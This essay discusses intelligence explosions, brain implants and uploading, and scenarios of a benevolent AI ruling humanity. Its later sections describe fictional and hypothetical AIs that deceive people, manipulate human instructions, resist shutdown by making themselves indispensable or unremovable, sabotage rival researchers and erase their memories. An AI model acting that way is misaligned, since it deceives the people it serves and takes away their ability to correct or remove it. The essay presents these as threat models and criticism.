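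Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. So by Clark's estimate, the feedback loop still needed people and might need them for years. The statements by Musk and the Collisons are also defensible only in Kurzweil's sense. Whatever the speakers meant, none of the measurements from AI laboratories supports their statements in Vinge's sense.

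Hassabis's remark fits the evidence best, since it implies that something is approaching but has not yet arrived. It is also the hardest to test, because progress in 2026 could look much the same whether an explosion follows or the pace levels off.

### What would tell an explosion from steady progress

A single rise in research speed isn't enough to distinguish a one-time speedup from an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles a laboratory's rate of progress and the rate then stays there, research is permanently faster but no longer accelerating. In an intelligence explosion, the rate keeps rising, to four times the original and then eight.

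A company can accelerate progress by adding chips and staff faster than before, so evaluators would also need to check the cause of any acceleration. The sign of an intelligence explosion would be that capabilities take less and less time to double over several generations of models, while computing power and human staff grow no faster than they used to. If the doubling time shortens and then stays constant, progress is fast but steady. Evaluators would have to measure open-ended work too, since otherwise they might detect an explosion only in tasks that a computer can mark.

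At 1.9 times the old rate, five years of earlier progress would take a little over two and a half years. Fitting it into six months would require ten times the old rate. METR has measured one change of pace, since October 2025, at one company. If an assessment a year later found four or five times the old rate without faster growth in chips or staff, the case for an explosion would be much stronger. If it found about twice the old rate again, that would support Naam's view.

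## Merging with technology

If AI comes to outthink people, they might keep up by becoming partly machine. The idea appeals to those who don't want to compete with a superintelligence or live under one. For it to work, merged people would have to think roughly as fast as the machines and still be the same people after the change.

### Degrees of merging

Writers use "merging" for anything from owning a phone to copying a mind into a computer. These cases can be roughly ordered by how far the machine reaches into the person.

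| Degree | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | Asking an AI agent to check a contract | Everyday |
| Wearing a tool | A headband that picks up signals through the skin | In use, but slow |
| An implant that restores a function | A chip that lets a paralysed person move a cursor | In trials, with one device on sale in China |
| An implant that adds a function | A chip that gives a healthy person a second, larger memory | Nobody has shown one |
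| Replacing brain tissue part by part | Artificial neurons that take over from living ones | Hypothetical |
| Mind uploading | A computer that reproduces the workings of a person's whole brain | Hypothetical |

In medicine, treatment brings someone back towards what healthy people can do, and enhancement takes them beyond it. By this test, enhancement of the body begins with an implant that adds a function. The classification depends on the result, so the same hardware can count as either. A chip that lets a paralysed woman type 40 words a minute is a treatment. If new software later lets her type 400, the chip becomes an enhancement without another operation.

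Tools also extend what people can do, and Vinge counted them as "intelligence amplification", a term that now also covers drugs, genes and implants. In 1993 he thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Sam Altman had a broader idea of merging. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one form. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objected that people who have intimate relationships with an AI have not merged with it. The objection is right about keeping pace with AI, since having a friend who thinks a thousand times faster does not make anyone think faster.

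Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, expect the later stages to require replacing neurons or uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses "posthuman" for beings so changed that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards".

### The case for merging

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Engineers could add to a working mind without having to understand what a mind is and build a whole one. His mostly modest suggestions included software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving them answers, and direct brain links for stroke patients, for whom even 100 bits a second would be very useful.

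Later developments have not supported this reasoning. AI companies trained systems on data, without first working out what human intelligence is, and those systems now do a good part of the companies' research. Brain implants, meanwhile, are still at the stage of restoring lost movement and speech. Vinge also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did compete and for some years could beat programs playing alone, but programs eventually became so strong that a human partner added little.

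In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. People would in effect gain extra layers of neocortex, as their ancestors did when their brains grew. On this view, the superintelligence of the 2040s would consist largely of enhanced humans, so it would not be a rival to humanity.

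In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that works through the brain of a conscious patient layer by layer. It writes a program that simulates each layer, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original at the press of a button, and then removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Moravec thought that improving the body would not be enough, since a genetically engineered superhuman would still be made of protein and would be inferior to a well-designed robot.

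Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, said the problem was bandwidth. He said the company's long-term purpose was a connection to the brain fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote his explanation: "You just can’t communicate through your fingers. It’s just too slow."

Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so people and AI should form one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over control.

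Altman has since softened his tone. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them (The Nation, 2026). He also has a financial interest in the idea of merging. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026) reports that OpenAI led an investment in January 2026 in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-interface company.

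The argument that merging with AI would prevent conflict is weaker than it looks, because peace depends on compatible aims. People who share a language and a household still fight. An AI could want what is good for people without any connection to their brains, and giving a hostile AI direct access to their brains would be a poor way to protect them.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a better case: people may need to merge with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. Someone has to be able to check what an AI is doing, even if it is benevolent. But this case depends on how much faster and more clearly a merged person could think.

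### What brain implants can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine, or sends signals from a machine into the brain. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's *LIFE* magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Before the operation, Arbaugh tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth, but now he moves a cursor by intending to move it.

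Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, up from 21 in January. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US regulator has allowed the company to start the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial whose results could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

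China has more recipients. About 120 people there had lived with an implant for over a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. That figure combines patients from several teams, so it is not comparable with Neuralink's. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) attributes more than 40 implants to one device, Beinao-1, and 42 to the company StairMed. It also reports that Synchron had implanted its device in ten people in the United States and Australia by November 2025. Adding these figures gives a little over 160 people, not counting university research.

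In March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, the first invasive BCI that any country has cleared for sale. It reads a person's intention to move and drives an air-powered glove that closes the hand, which is a real medical gain but far from connecting the neocortex to the cloud. Fourteen people had received it commercially by 5 December. The first told Yicai Global that he could now pick up objects and pour water, though he wanted finer control of his fingers. In clinical follow-up, 81.3% of participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands a year after surgery, even without external devices.

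Brain implants let people communicate faster than before, but still more slowly than healthy speech. One implant has decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, and another has decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an expert typist. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that by August 2026 people were using implants at home at speeds approaching natural conversation. Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that a headband interface carried 0.3 to 0.5 bits of information a second, compared with about five or six for an ordinary mouse.

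Nobody has yet shown that an implant lets a healthy person think faster or better. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active human trials, for people who have lost the use of their limbs or their speech, and a planned one for people with severely impaired vision. All of these uses are in the third row of the scale.

Using implants for enhancement would also change the balance of risk. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed reports of neurological and wound complications, and of people losing abilities they had come to depend on a device for. Because the studies are small, sometimes include the same patients and often lack long-term follow-up, Tu would not treat any type of implant as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy volunteer would be endangering a working brain for a benefit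 that is still hypothetical.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak, so a better connection would let them convey more of their thoughts. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

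Their simplest example is an expert typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits a second. Slow fingers might explain this rate, so Zheng and Meister also considered people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has some 43 quintillion arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. The competitor therefore took in roughly 12 bits a second while hardly using their hands.

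Across a dozen activities, the estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to about 50 for recognising objects, while the senses take in around a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

Zimmer (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who thinks that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, which are what matter for directing an AI. Implant makers do not dispute the scale of the limit either. Angle puts the ceiling at under 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant maker Paradromics. Going from 10 to 50 would be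 only a fivefold gain, while machines might run thousands of times faster.

More electrodes would still help. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that recovering even a slow stream of intentions from noisy brain activity can take a huge amount of raw data. Jiang also distinguishes between what an interface records, what a computer can decode, and what the person means to say. A speech implant might pick up a word that its user considered and rejected, so the user has to select or confirm what goes out. As decoding improves, this confirmation takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

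Sending skills into the brain looks even harder. A pianist's skill depends on her particular hands, muscles and hearing, so copying the pattern of activity from her cortex into someone else's would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts and concepts directly into memory.

Vikash Gilja, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, suggested in Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) that Musk imagines a different use of bandwidth, sending mental images straight from one brain to another. This could be a new and valuable way to communicate, but it would not obviously make anyone think faster, since people already look at detailed pictures all day and take in only a few bits of them at a time.

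The strongest reply to Zheng and Meister is that nobody knows why the limit exists. They considered noisy neurons, redundancy and the brain's evolutionary origins in steering towards food, but found no convincing explanation. The front part of the human brain alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, yet people can follow only one train of thought at a time. If the cause is the way these plentiful neurons are arranged, engineers might one day be able to rearrange them. Jiang also considers it an open empirical question whether a faster inner stream of plans or meanings exists. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that a better connection to a computer is enough, but much less against changing the brain itself.

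### How the slow part limits the whole

A person with a low information rate can still be useful, because a few words can set a large organisation to work and could do the same for an AI. The low rate becomes a problem when the AI has to wait for the person's words.

Suppose an analyst who has merged with a machine does a job that takes 100 minutes. Her machine part handles 90 minutes of it, and the other 10 go to choices that must pass through her biological brain. If engineers make the machine part a thousand times faster, its 90 minutes shrink to about five seconds, but her brain still takes 10 minutes, so she finishes the whole job only 9.9 times as fast. Making the machine part a million times faster instead would save only about five more seconds.

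If a share b of the job needs the brain and the machine does the rest s times as fast as before, the whole job goes 1/(b + (1 − b)/s) times as fast. When s is 1,000, b has to be tiny for the analyst to get close to the machine's pace.

| Share of the job that needs the brain | Time in the brain | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 1 minute | 91 times |
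| 0.1% | 6 seconds | 500 times |
| None | None | 1,000 times |

To reach half the machine's speed, she could give each job at most six seconds of thought. At 10 bits a second, that is 60 bits, or about a dozen typed words. She could approve or refuse the result but hardly understand it, so she would have to give up most of her part in the work to keep pace.

She could also oversee many jobs at once to keep the machine busy. This would raise her total output, but each job would still have to wait for her, and she would think no more deeply about each one. A tenfold gain in productivity would still be enormous by today's standards, and it might be plenty in a world without independent AI. But a separate AI with the same machine part and no brain to wait for would finish about a hundred jobs in the time she took to finish one. Any employer or army that cared mainly about speed would have a reason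 to leave her out.

### Replacing the biological part

Defenders of merging can reply that the brain need not stay biological. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts that people who want to match the machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" in the long run. He describes three main ways to do it:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it and record the neurons and connections in each layer, then load the results into a computer.
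- In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their place one at a time.
- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves the original unharmed. When Chalmers wrote, no such scanner was on the horizon.

This reply answers the arithmetic objection, because b falls to zero if nothing has to pass through living tissue. But running a human mind faster does not make it smarter, as Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog showed. An upload of an ordinary lawyer, running a thousand times faster, would still reason like an ordinary lawyer. To match a superintelligence that thought better as well as faster, she would also have to let engineers redesign how she thinks.

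Uploads would probably also find unmerged relatives very hard to talk to. To an upload thinking a thousand times faster than a human, a one-second pause in conversation would feel like nearly 17 minutes. Uploads would probably spend most of their time with one another and with machines.

### Whether the same person survives

Uploading helps people keep pace only if they survive it. Chalmers divides the question of survival into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

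Chalmers asks what would happen to consciousness if engineers replaced a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that responded to every signal in exactly the same way. The person would behave as before and say that nothing had changed. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to switch it off. If it faded gradually, people with half their experience gone would sincerely insist that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

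The argument works only if silicon parts can copy everything relevant that neurons do. Theorists who think only living things can be conscious could accept the strange cases and say that the patient's consciousness really would fade without the patient noticing. Chalmers also predicts that most people will be convinced once their friends have partly uploaded and seem normal. They may well be, but the friends would seem normal whether or not they were still conscious, because the parts were designed to produce the same behaviour.

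The question of identity is harder, as Chalmers shows with a man called Dave whose brain is scanned and copied without harm. There are then two conscious beings, the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave, and it seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain would make DigiDave Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin.

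Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Losing any particular 1% seems unlikely to end his life, so the fully artificial man at the end seems to be Dave. If the process can take years, it could presumably take hours, or even seconds. An instant replacement would then seem to preserve him too, which contradicts the conclusion about the digital twin.

Both arguments have replies. Someone who accepts that destructive uploading is death can say that the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to for a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time. An optimist can say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, a case philosophers call fission. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. Other philosophers disagree about a similar case.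 In a 2009 survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, while 31% thought this would be death.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *Artificial You* (2019) she argues against the idea that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can move between computers, because many machines could run the same pattern at once and one person cannot be many people. She does not think that making the changes gradually removes the danger, since many small changes could still produce a different person. This is a serious challenge to the gradual argument, but it also raises the question of whether someone stays the same person through ordinary life, in which the brain constantly replaces its matter and people change a great deal between the ages of ten and seventy.

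Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading is a bad bet even if it would probably work. He draws on John Searle's argument that a computer does not understand anything merely by running the right program. If Searle is right, an upload might have no mind, and the person who uploaded would have died for nothing. Someone who stays biological keeps a life that medicine could make long and good. Agar also opposes radical enhancement short of uploading, because it could cut people off from the experiences and attachments they value as human beings.

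Agar's bet depends on life remaining good for people who stay biological. Chalmers says he would happily choose gradual uploading over "an increasingly slow biological embodiment". Agar's caution would look sensible if unmerged people were safe and respected. But if they were at the mercy of much faster minds, uploading would look like a better gamble, though people would then be choosing it out of fear.

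Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, thought that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, such as your memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is identical to you. In a case of fission, neither of the two later people is strictly identical to the original, but the original has lost nothing worth caring about. On this view, Dave need not settle whether DigiDave is really him before deciding to upload.

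This helps with copying but less with radical enhancement, because psychological connections can weaken. An upload that keeps redesigning itself might remember being Dave the way an adult remembers being two years old. Vinge saw the same problem with immortality. He wrote that a mind that never grows would eventually resemble a tape loop, but one that has grown enough may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. So if Parfit is right, it is a matter of degree whether a person has kept pace with superintelligence or has produced a descendant that did. Altman came close to conceding this in 2017 when he wrote that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants".

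### People who do not merge

Some people would refuse to merge on religious or moral grounds, and others would be unable to afford it or too ill for the surgery. Children would also start out unmerged, unless parents had the right to enhance them before they could consent. So even a society that merged almost completely could still include many ordinary humans. The physicist Max Tegmark has imagined worlds in which humans, cyborgs and AIs live side by side.

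People who did not merge might find former humans with superhuman abilities no easier to live with than machines. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could not promise this. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He still saw a reason for hope, because people who became their own successors would remember where they came from. This is only limited comfort, since people who rose from poverty to power have not reliably treated the poor well.

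Vinge hoped at best for "benign treatment" of those who stayed behind, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. They might live very comfortably, but they would not really be the masters. Zheng and Meister picture a future in which machines do all the driving, engineers rebuild the roads for minds far faster than ours, and people have to keep off them, as snails should keep off highways.

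People can therefore merge with machines and still become obsolete, in the sense that nobody needs their work or judgement any more. The analyst with a machine part a thousand times faster than her brain has merged, but her brain mainly causes delay. If she hands more of each job to the machine part, she becomes obsolete even though she is still part of the enhanced system. If she replaces her brain, she may keep pace, but only if the arguments of Chalmers or Parfit hold, and perhaps as something she would now regard as a descendant.

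She could also come to depend on whoever maintains the machine. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies making retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A company that could switch off part of someone's memory, or raise the price of keeping it, would have far more power over that person than any phone maker has today, and so would an AI that maintained the implants. People, merged or not, would be safe only if they could take that power back or if whoever held it chose not to abuse it.

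## The benevolent AI that takes charge

People who never merge with machines, or who merge and still fall behind, might live under an AI that has power over them but never abuses it. Novelists have described that life for almost eighty years, and by 2026 people were also discussing it in connection with what AI companies are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI systems might one day distribute resources among people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. Amodei stressed how uncertain this was. An AI safety researcher objected, in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), that such an AI would act as a parent, rewarding and punishing its human children, and would therefore be "rather close to a benevolent dictator".

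### Five conditions

The scenario has five conditions:

1. A superintelligence exists.
2. It wishes people well.
3. It holds effective control, so nobody can overrule or remove it.
4. People survive and live in comfort.
5. They no longer develop, and they no longer direct their own future.

Without any one of these, the result is a different scenario.

| Missing condition | What remains |
|---|---|
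| Superintelligence | A paternal state, run by people whom a revolution could remove |
| Goodwill | An AI that destroys people or keeps them for its own purposes |
| Control | A brilliant adviser that people can ignore or switch off |
| Comfort | A well-meaning ruler that asks people to endure hardship, perhaps for their descendants' sake |
| Loss of development and direction | A guardian that prevents disasters and leaves the rest to people |

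This scenario differs from a hostile takeover because the AI acts in people's interest. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagined "conquerors", AIs that get rid of people because they regard them as a threat or a waste of resources. He compared people facing such AIs to elephants 100,000 years ago, which could not have guessed that humans would one day kill them to carve ornaments from their tusks. Either kind of AI would first have to make itself impossible to remove, so the two scenarios could begin in the same way, and people might not learn which kind they had until afterwards.

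If a few people own the AI and give it orders, they rule and the AI is their tool. Tegmark calls this an "enslaved god", and thinks it could produce anything from a world without disease to brutal repression, depending on the owners. Everyone else might find it hard to tell whether the owners or the AI was in charge, because the same machines would hand out the same goods either way. But owners die, quarrel and change their minds, and their successors may have worse aims. Amodei has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". A post on Windows on Theory asks whether the AI or the company that owns the data center would rule that country, and argues that no single party should.

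A world of drugged pleasure is harder to distinguish from this scenario, because it could technically meet all five conditions. The two differ in what the AI counts as good for people. An AI that tried only to maximise the happiness people report could put everyone on a morphine drip. Tegmark's benevolent dictator has a more complex idea of human flourishing, so its subjects still choose, argue and make things. They can also be dissatisfied with their comfort, unlike someone on the drip.

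### Obsolescence, subordination and stagnation

People who discuss this scenario tend to treat three losses as one, though each can happen without the others. People are obsolete when nobody needs their work or judgement. They are subordinate when they cannot overrule or remove the power that governs them. They stagnate when their abilities, knowledge and projects stop developing.

On a hypothetical island, machines do all the work and give better advice than any islander. The islanders elect a council that can switch the machines off and sometimes rejects their advice. People spend their days learning languages and building sailing boats, each faster than the last, though nobody needs the boats. The islanders are obsolete, but they still govern themselves and keep improving.

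Around 1940 the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues developed a bomber while prisoners of the Soviet state. They were subordinate, with no power over their jailers, but they were neither stagnant nor obsolete, because their skills kept growing and the state badly needed their work.

A society can stagnate even if no outsider rules it and none of its members are superfluous. A remote farming village, for example, might govern itself and need everyone's work at harvest, yet plough, build and sing exactly as it did three hundred years ago.

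One loss can lead to another, because a government that does not depend on its people's work or taxes has less reason to listen to them. Obsolete people may therefore find it harder to avoid subordination. But a remedy for one loss may do nothing for the others. More interesting work would not have freed Tupolev, and the village already governs itself, so self-government would not restore what it has lost.

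### Robots that forbid all risk

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, is the classic warning about a benevolent AI that takes charge. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop staffed by sleek black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls all the humanoids, and they tell Underhill that they have already ended human unhappiness on many other worlds.

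The humanoids take over without violence. They offer every household a free trial and ask business owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' deposits, refuses Underhill another loan. One of his salesmen resigns because his own new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and says that driving is too dangerous for people, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It doesn't want to punish him, and it adds that police will be unnecessary once humanoids supervise everyone completely.

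People in the story first become obsolete and soon afterwards subordinate, largely by signing contracts. According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, the humanoids lobotomise those who later resist into passive acceptance, and Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* adds that the operation can remove even the memory of having rebelled. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes a regime that forbids anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", and banning everything new is stagnation almost by definition.

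The problem is the humanoids' rule itself, since they never break it or turn against people. Its commands to obey people and to guard them conflict whenever someone wants to do something risky, and the humanoids always put guarding first. The rule doesn't mention learning, choosing or achieving anything. The humanoids do aim at human happiness, but once they secure it by surgery, the result resembles a world of drugged pleasure. Galaxy Press interprets the folded hands of the title and the final image as a sign that fighting back is futile, but they also show someone who has nothing left to do.

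### Machines that steer unseen

Three years later Asimov (1950) imagined a gentler regime in "The Evitable Conflict", a story in *I, Robot*. Four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small faults. World Steel produces too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind, and output drops at a Spanish mercury mine. He suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking orders from computers, is ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society.

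The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the plan will fail because nobody can really disobey the Machines. The Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and adjusts its next instruction to allow for it. If a manager always orders a tenth less steel than the Machine recommends, the Machine can get 100 tonnes ordered by recommending 111. She argues that the faults are deliberate. The Machines may not harm humanity or allow it to come to harm, and they have concluded that their own destruction would harm it most. So they are easing their opponents out of important positions as gently as they can, as with one man who loses his factory but gets another job.

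Humans here are subordinate to the Machines, but the Machines still need them. Cotton buyers, for instance, grade a bale by handling a tuft of it, and nobody can explain to a Machine what the buyers are feeling for. There is no general stagnation, since two of the world's four regions are growing very fast, but it could come if the Machines judged it best. Calvin speculates that people might be happier in a farming society with a smaller population and less culture, in which case the Machines would move them toward one, preferably without telling them.

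Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess. When Byerley asked a Machine about the faults, it replied that no explanation was possible, and she thinks it withheld the reason because the truth would hurt people's pride. So even Byerley, who heads the world government, cannot find out for certain who is governing.

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future. Calvin answers that it "never had any, really", because it was always subject to climate, war and economic forces. Her answer is only partly convincing. Over the centuries people learned to predict floods and build against them, but the Machines are a different kind of power because they anticipate their opponents and move them to other jobs. Philosophers disagree about whether a power that is hidden and kind makes people unfree.

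### People as pets

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the best-known comparison between future humans and pets when he said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." People often repeat the line as a joke, but *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, reported it as part of a warning. Minsky and his colleagues at MIT feared that a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences might come to put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. "Once the computers got control," Minsky said, "we might never get it back." People would then survive only as long as the computers let them.

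Minsky also explained how computers could gain control without using force. He said that switching off a system that runs a whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. The people in charge might still have a switch, but using it would do too much harm. He expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which was badly wrong, but his argument about dependence does not depend on that timetable.

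The other two losses, obsolescence and stagnation, appear separately in Darrach's article. Minsky thought that automating routine work could "rehumanize" people by giving billions of them time to do as they pleased, which amounts to welcoming a kind of obsolescence. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, worried that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people with "the diseases of leisure", a kind of stagnation that could happen even if no computer ever ruled anybody.

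Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the fate that Minsky had feared. According to Fortune (2015), he told a technology conference in June 2015 that the idea of AI being in charge of everything had scared him at first but now comforted him. He expected robots to be in charge hundreds of years from now and to treat people much as people treat dogs, which he said would "turn out really good for humans". The Independent's *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* quotes him as saying that people want to be "the family pet" and to have someone look after them all the time, although its headline makes his prediction sound like a warning.

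Comparing people under a benevolent AI to family dogs is less comforting than it may seem. A family dog is subordinate and, unlike a sheepdog, mostly obsolete. Its owner decides what it eats and whether it breeds. Affection does not guarantee good decisions. Breeders who were very fond of bulldogs gave them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. People would also have to give up their plans for their species in exchange for being cared for, whereas a dog has no such plans to lose.

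### The attractive version

People who like the idea of living under a benevolent AI usually point to the Culture, the galactic society in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where its people live. The Culture has no money and hardly any law. Its people live for centuries, can change sex, and have glands that release drugs on demand. They vote on some major questions, including whether to go to war, and anyone who dislikes the Culture can leave.

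Banks also gave the critics a hearing. Horza, the main character of the first novel, fights for the Culture's enemies because he objects to a society run by machines. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion called Gurgeh travels to a cruel empire to compete in the game on which its whole social order depends, and his success helps to bring the empire down. The Culture's secret service wanted him to go and used a drone to pressure him, but Gurgeh believes the drone is a disgraced one acting for itself. The cause is good, and Gurgeh plays the best games of his life, but he has little understanding of his own choices, just as Byerley had little understanding of the steel market.

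People in the Culture are almost entirely obsolete, and in practice they are subordinate, since they could not defeat the Minds in a fight. Not all of them stagnate. Some do little but enjoy themselves, while others master difficult arts or join the branch that deals with other civilisations. Much of the Culture's appeal comes from this variety, the freedom to leave, and Banks's decision to make most of the Minds kind and rather fond of people. His decision as a novelist is not evidence that real AIs would be like that.

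### A dictator, a god and a zookeeper

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises Tegmark's twelve possible futures in a sentence or so each. Some end with human extinction, and in others people never build a superintelligence. Six help to show what a benevolent AI in charge would and would not be like.

The closest match is the "benevolent dictator". One AI runs the world, everybody knows it, and most people approve. It has ended poverty, disease and nearly all crime. Everyone has a bracelet or implant that lets the AI watch, punish, sedate or execute them. To allow for different tastes, the AI has divided the Earth into sectors. In the knowledge sector, people learn as much as they can about any subject, and can ask the AI to lead them close to a discovery and let them make the last step. Other sectors are for art, wild parties, computer games, wilderness or traditional farming, and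 many are religious. People who break the rules go to a prison sector.

In every sector, nobody may harm another person, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and someone who breaks one can usually choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment. Two women who fall in love in a sector that jails people for homosexuality must therefore go to prison or leave their friends for good. The AI teaches all children that other sectors exist and that they are free to move there.

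The ban on rivals matters to anyone who hopes to merge with machines, because it would presumably stop people from enhancing or uploading themselves far enough to become superintelligent and able to challenge the AI.

Tegmark foresees plenty of complaints. Some people want more say in shaping their society, but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others want more children than its population policy allows. Gun enthusiasts resent the weapons ban, and some scientists resent the ban on building a superintelligence. Many people are outraged by what happens in other sectors and fear that their children will move there. Over time, many also come to feel that their lives are "pleasant but ultimately meaningless", because although they can climb rocks or rediscover laws of physics, they know that the AI has already found the answers and would give them anything they asked for.

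This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's earlier statement that most people there find life highly fulfilling. Perhaps they do at first, until the novelty wears off. But an AI with a subtle understanding of human flourishing ought to notice that its subjects are becoming miserable and do something about it.

The AI might act as a "protector god", hiding so well that many people doubt it exists and intervening only in ways that leave them feeling in control. Had it existed in the 1930s, for example, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It can also give people ideas for useful inventions in their sleep. But it must let some preventable suffering happen, since too many lucky escapes would give it away. People also have much less advanced technology than the dictator's subjects, because they have to reinvent and understand it themselves, and the AI may hold back their progress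 to avoid detection.

A "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that aims only to prevent anyone from building another, while interfering as little as possible. It would begin by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves. If some researchers persisted, it might distract them, sabotage their work or even erase their memories of it. Otherwise it would leave people alone. Its makers may have meant well, but it would not look after people or stop them from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct.

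In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some humans for much the same reasons people keep pandas. Tegmark points out that zoos exist to make humans happy, not pandas, so human life in the AI's zoo would be less fulfilling than it could be. He adds that well-meaning designers could also cause this outcome. If they told an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy, it might confine them, keep them happy with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of the Earth for something else.

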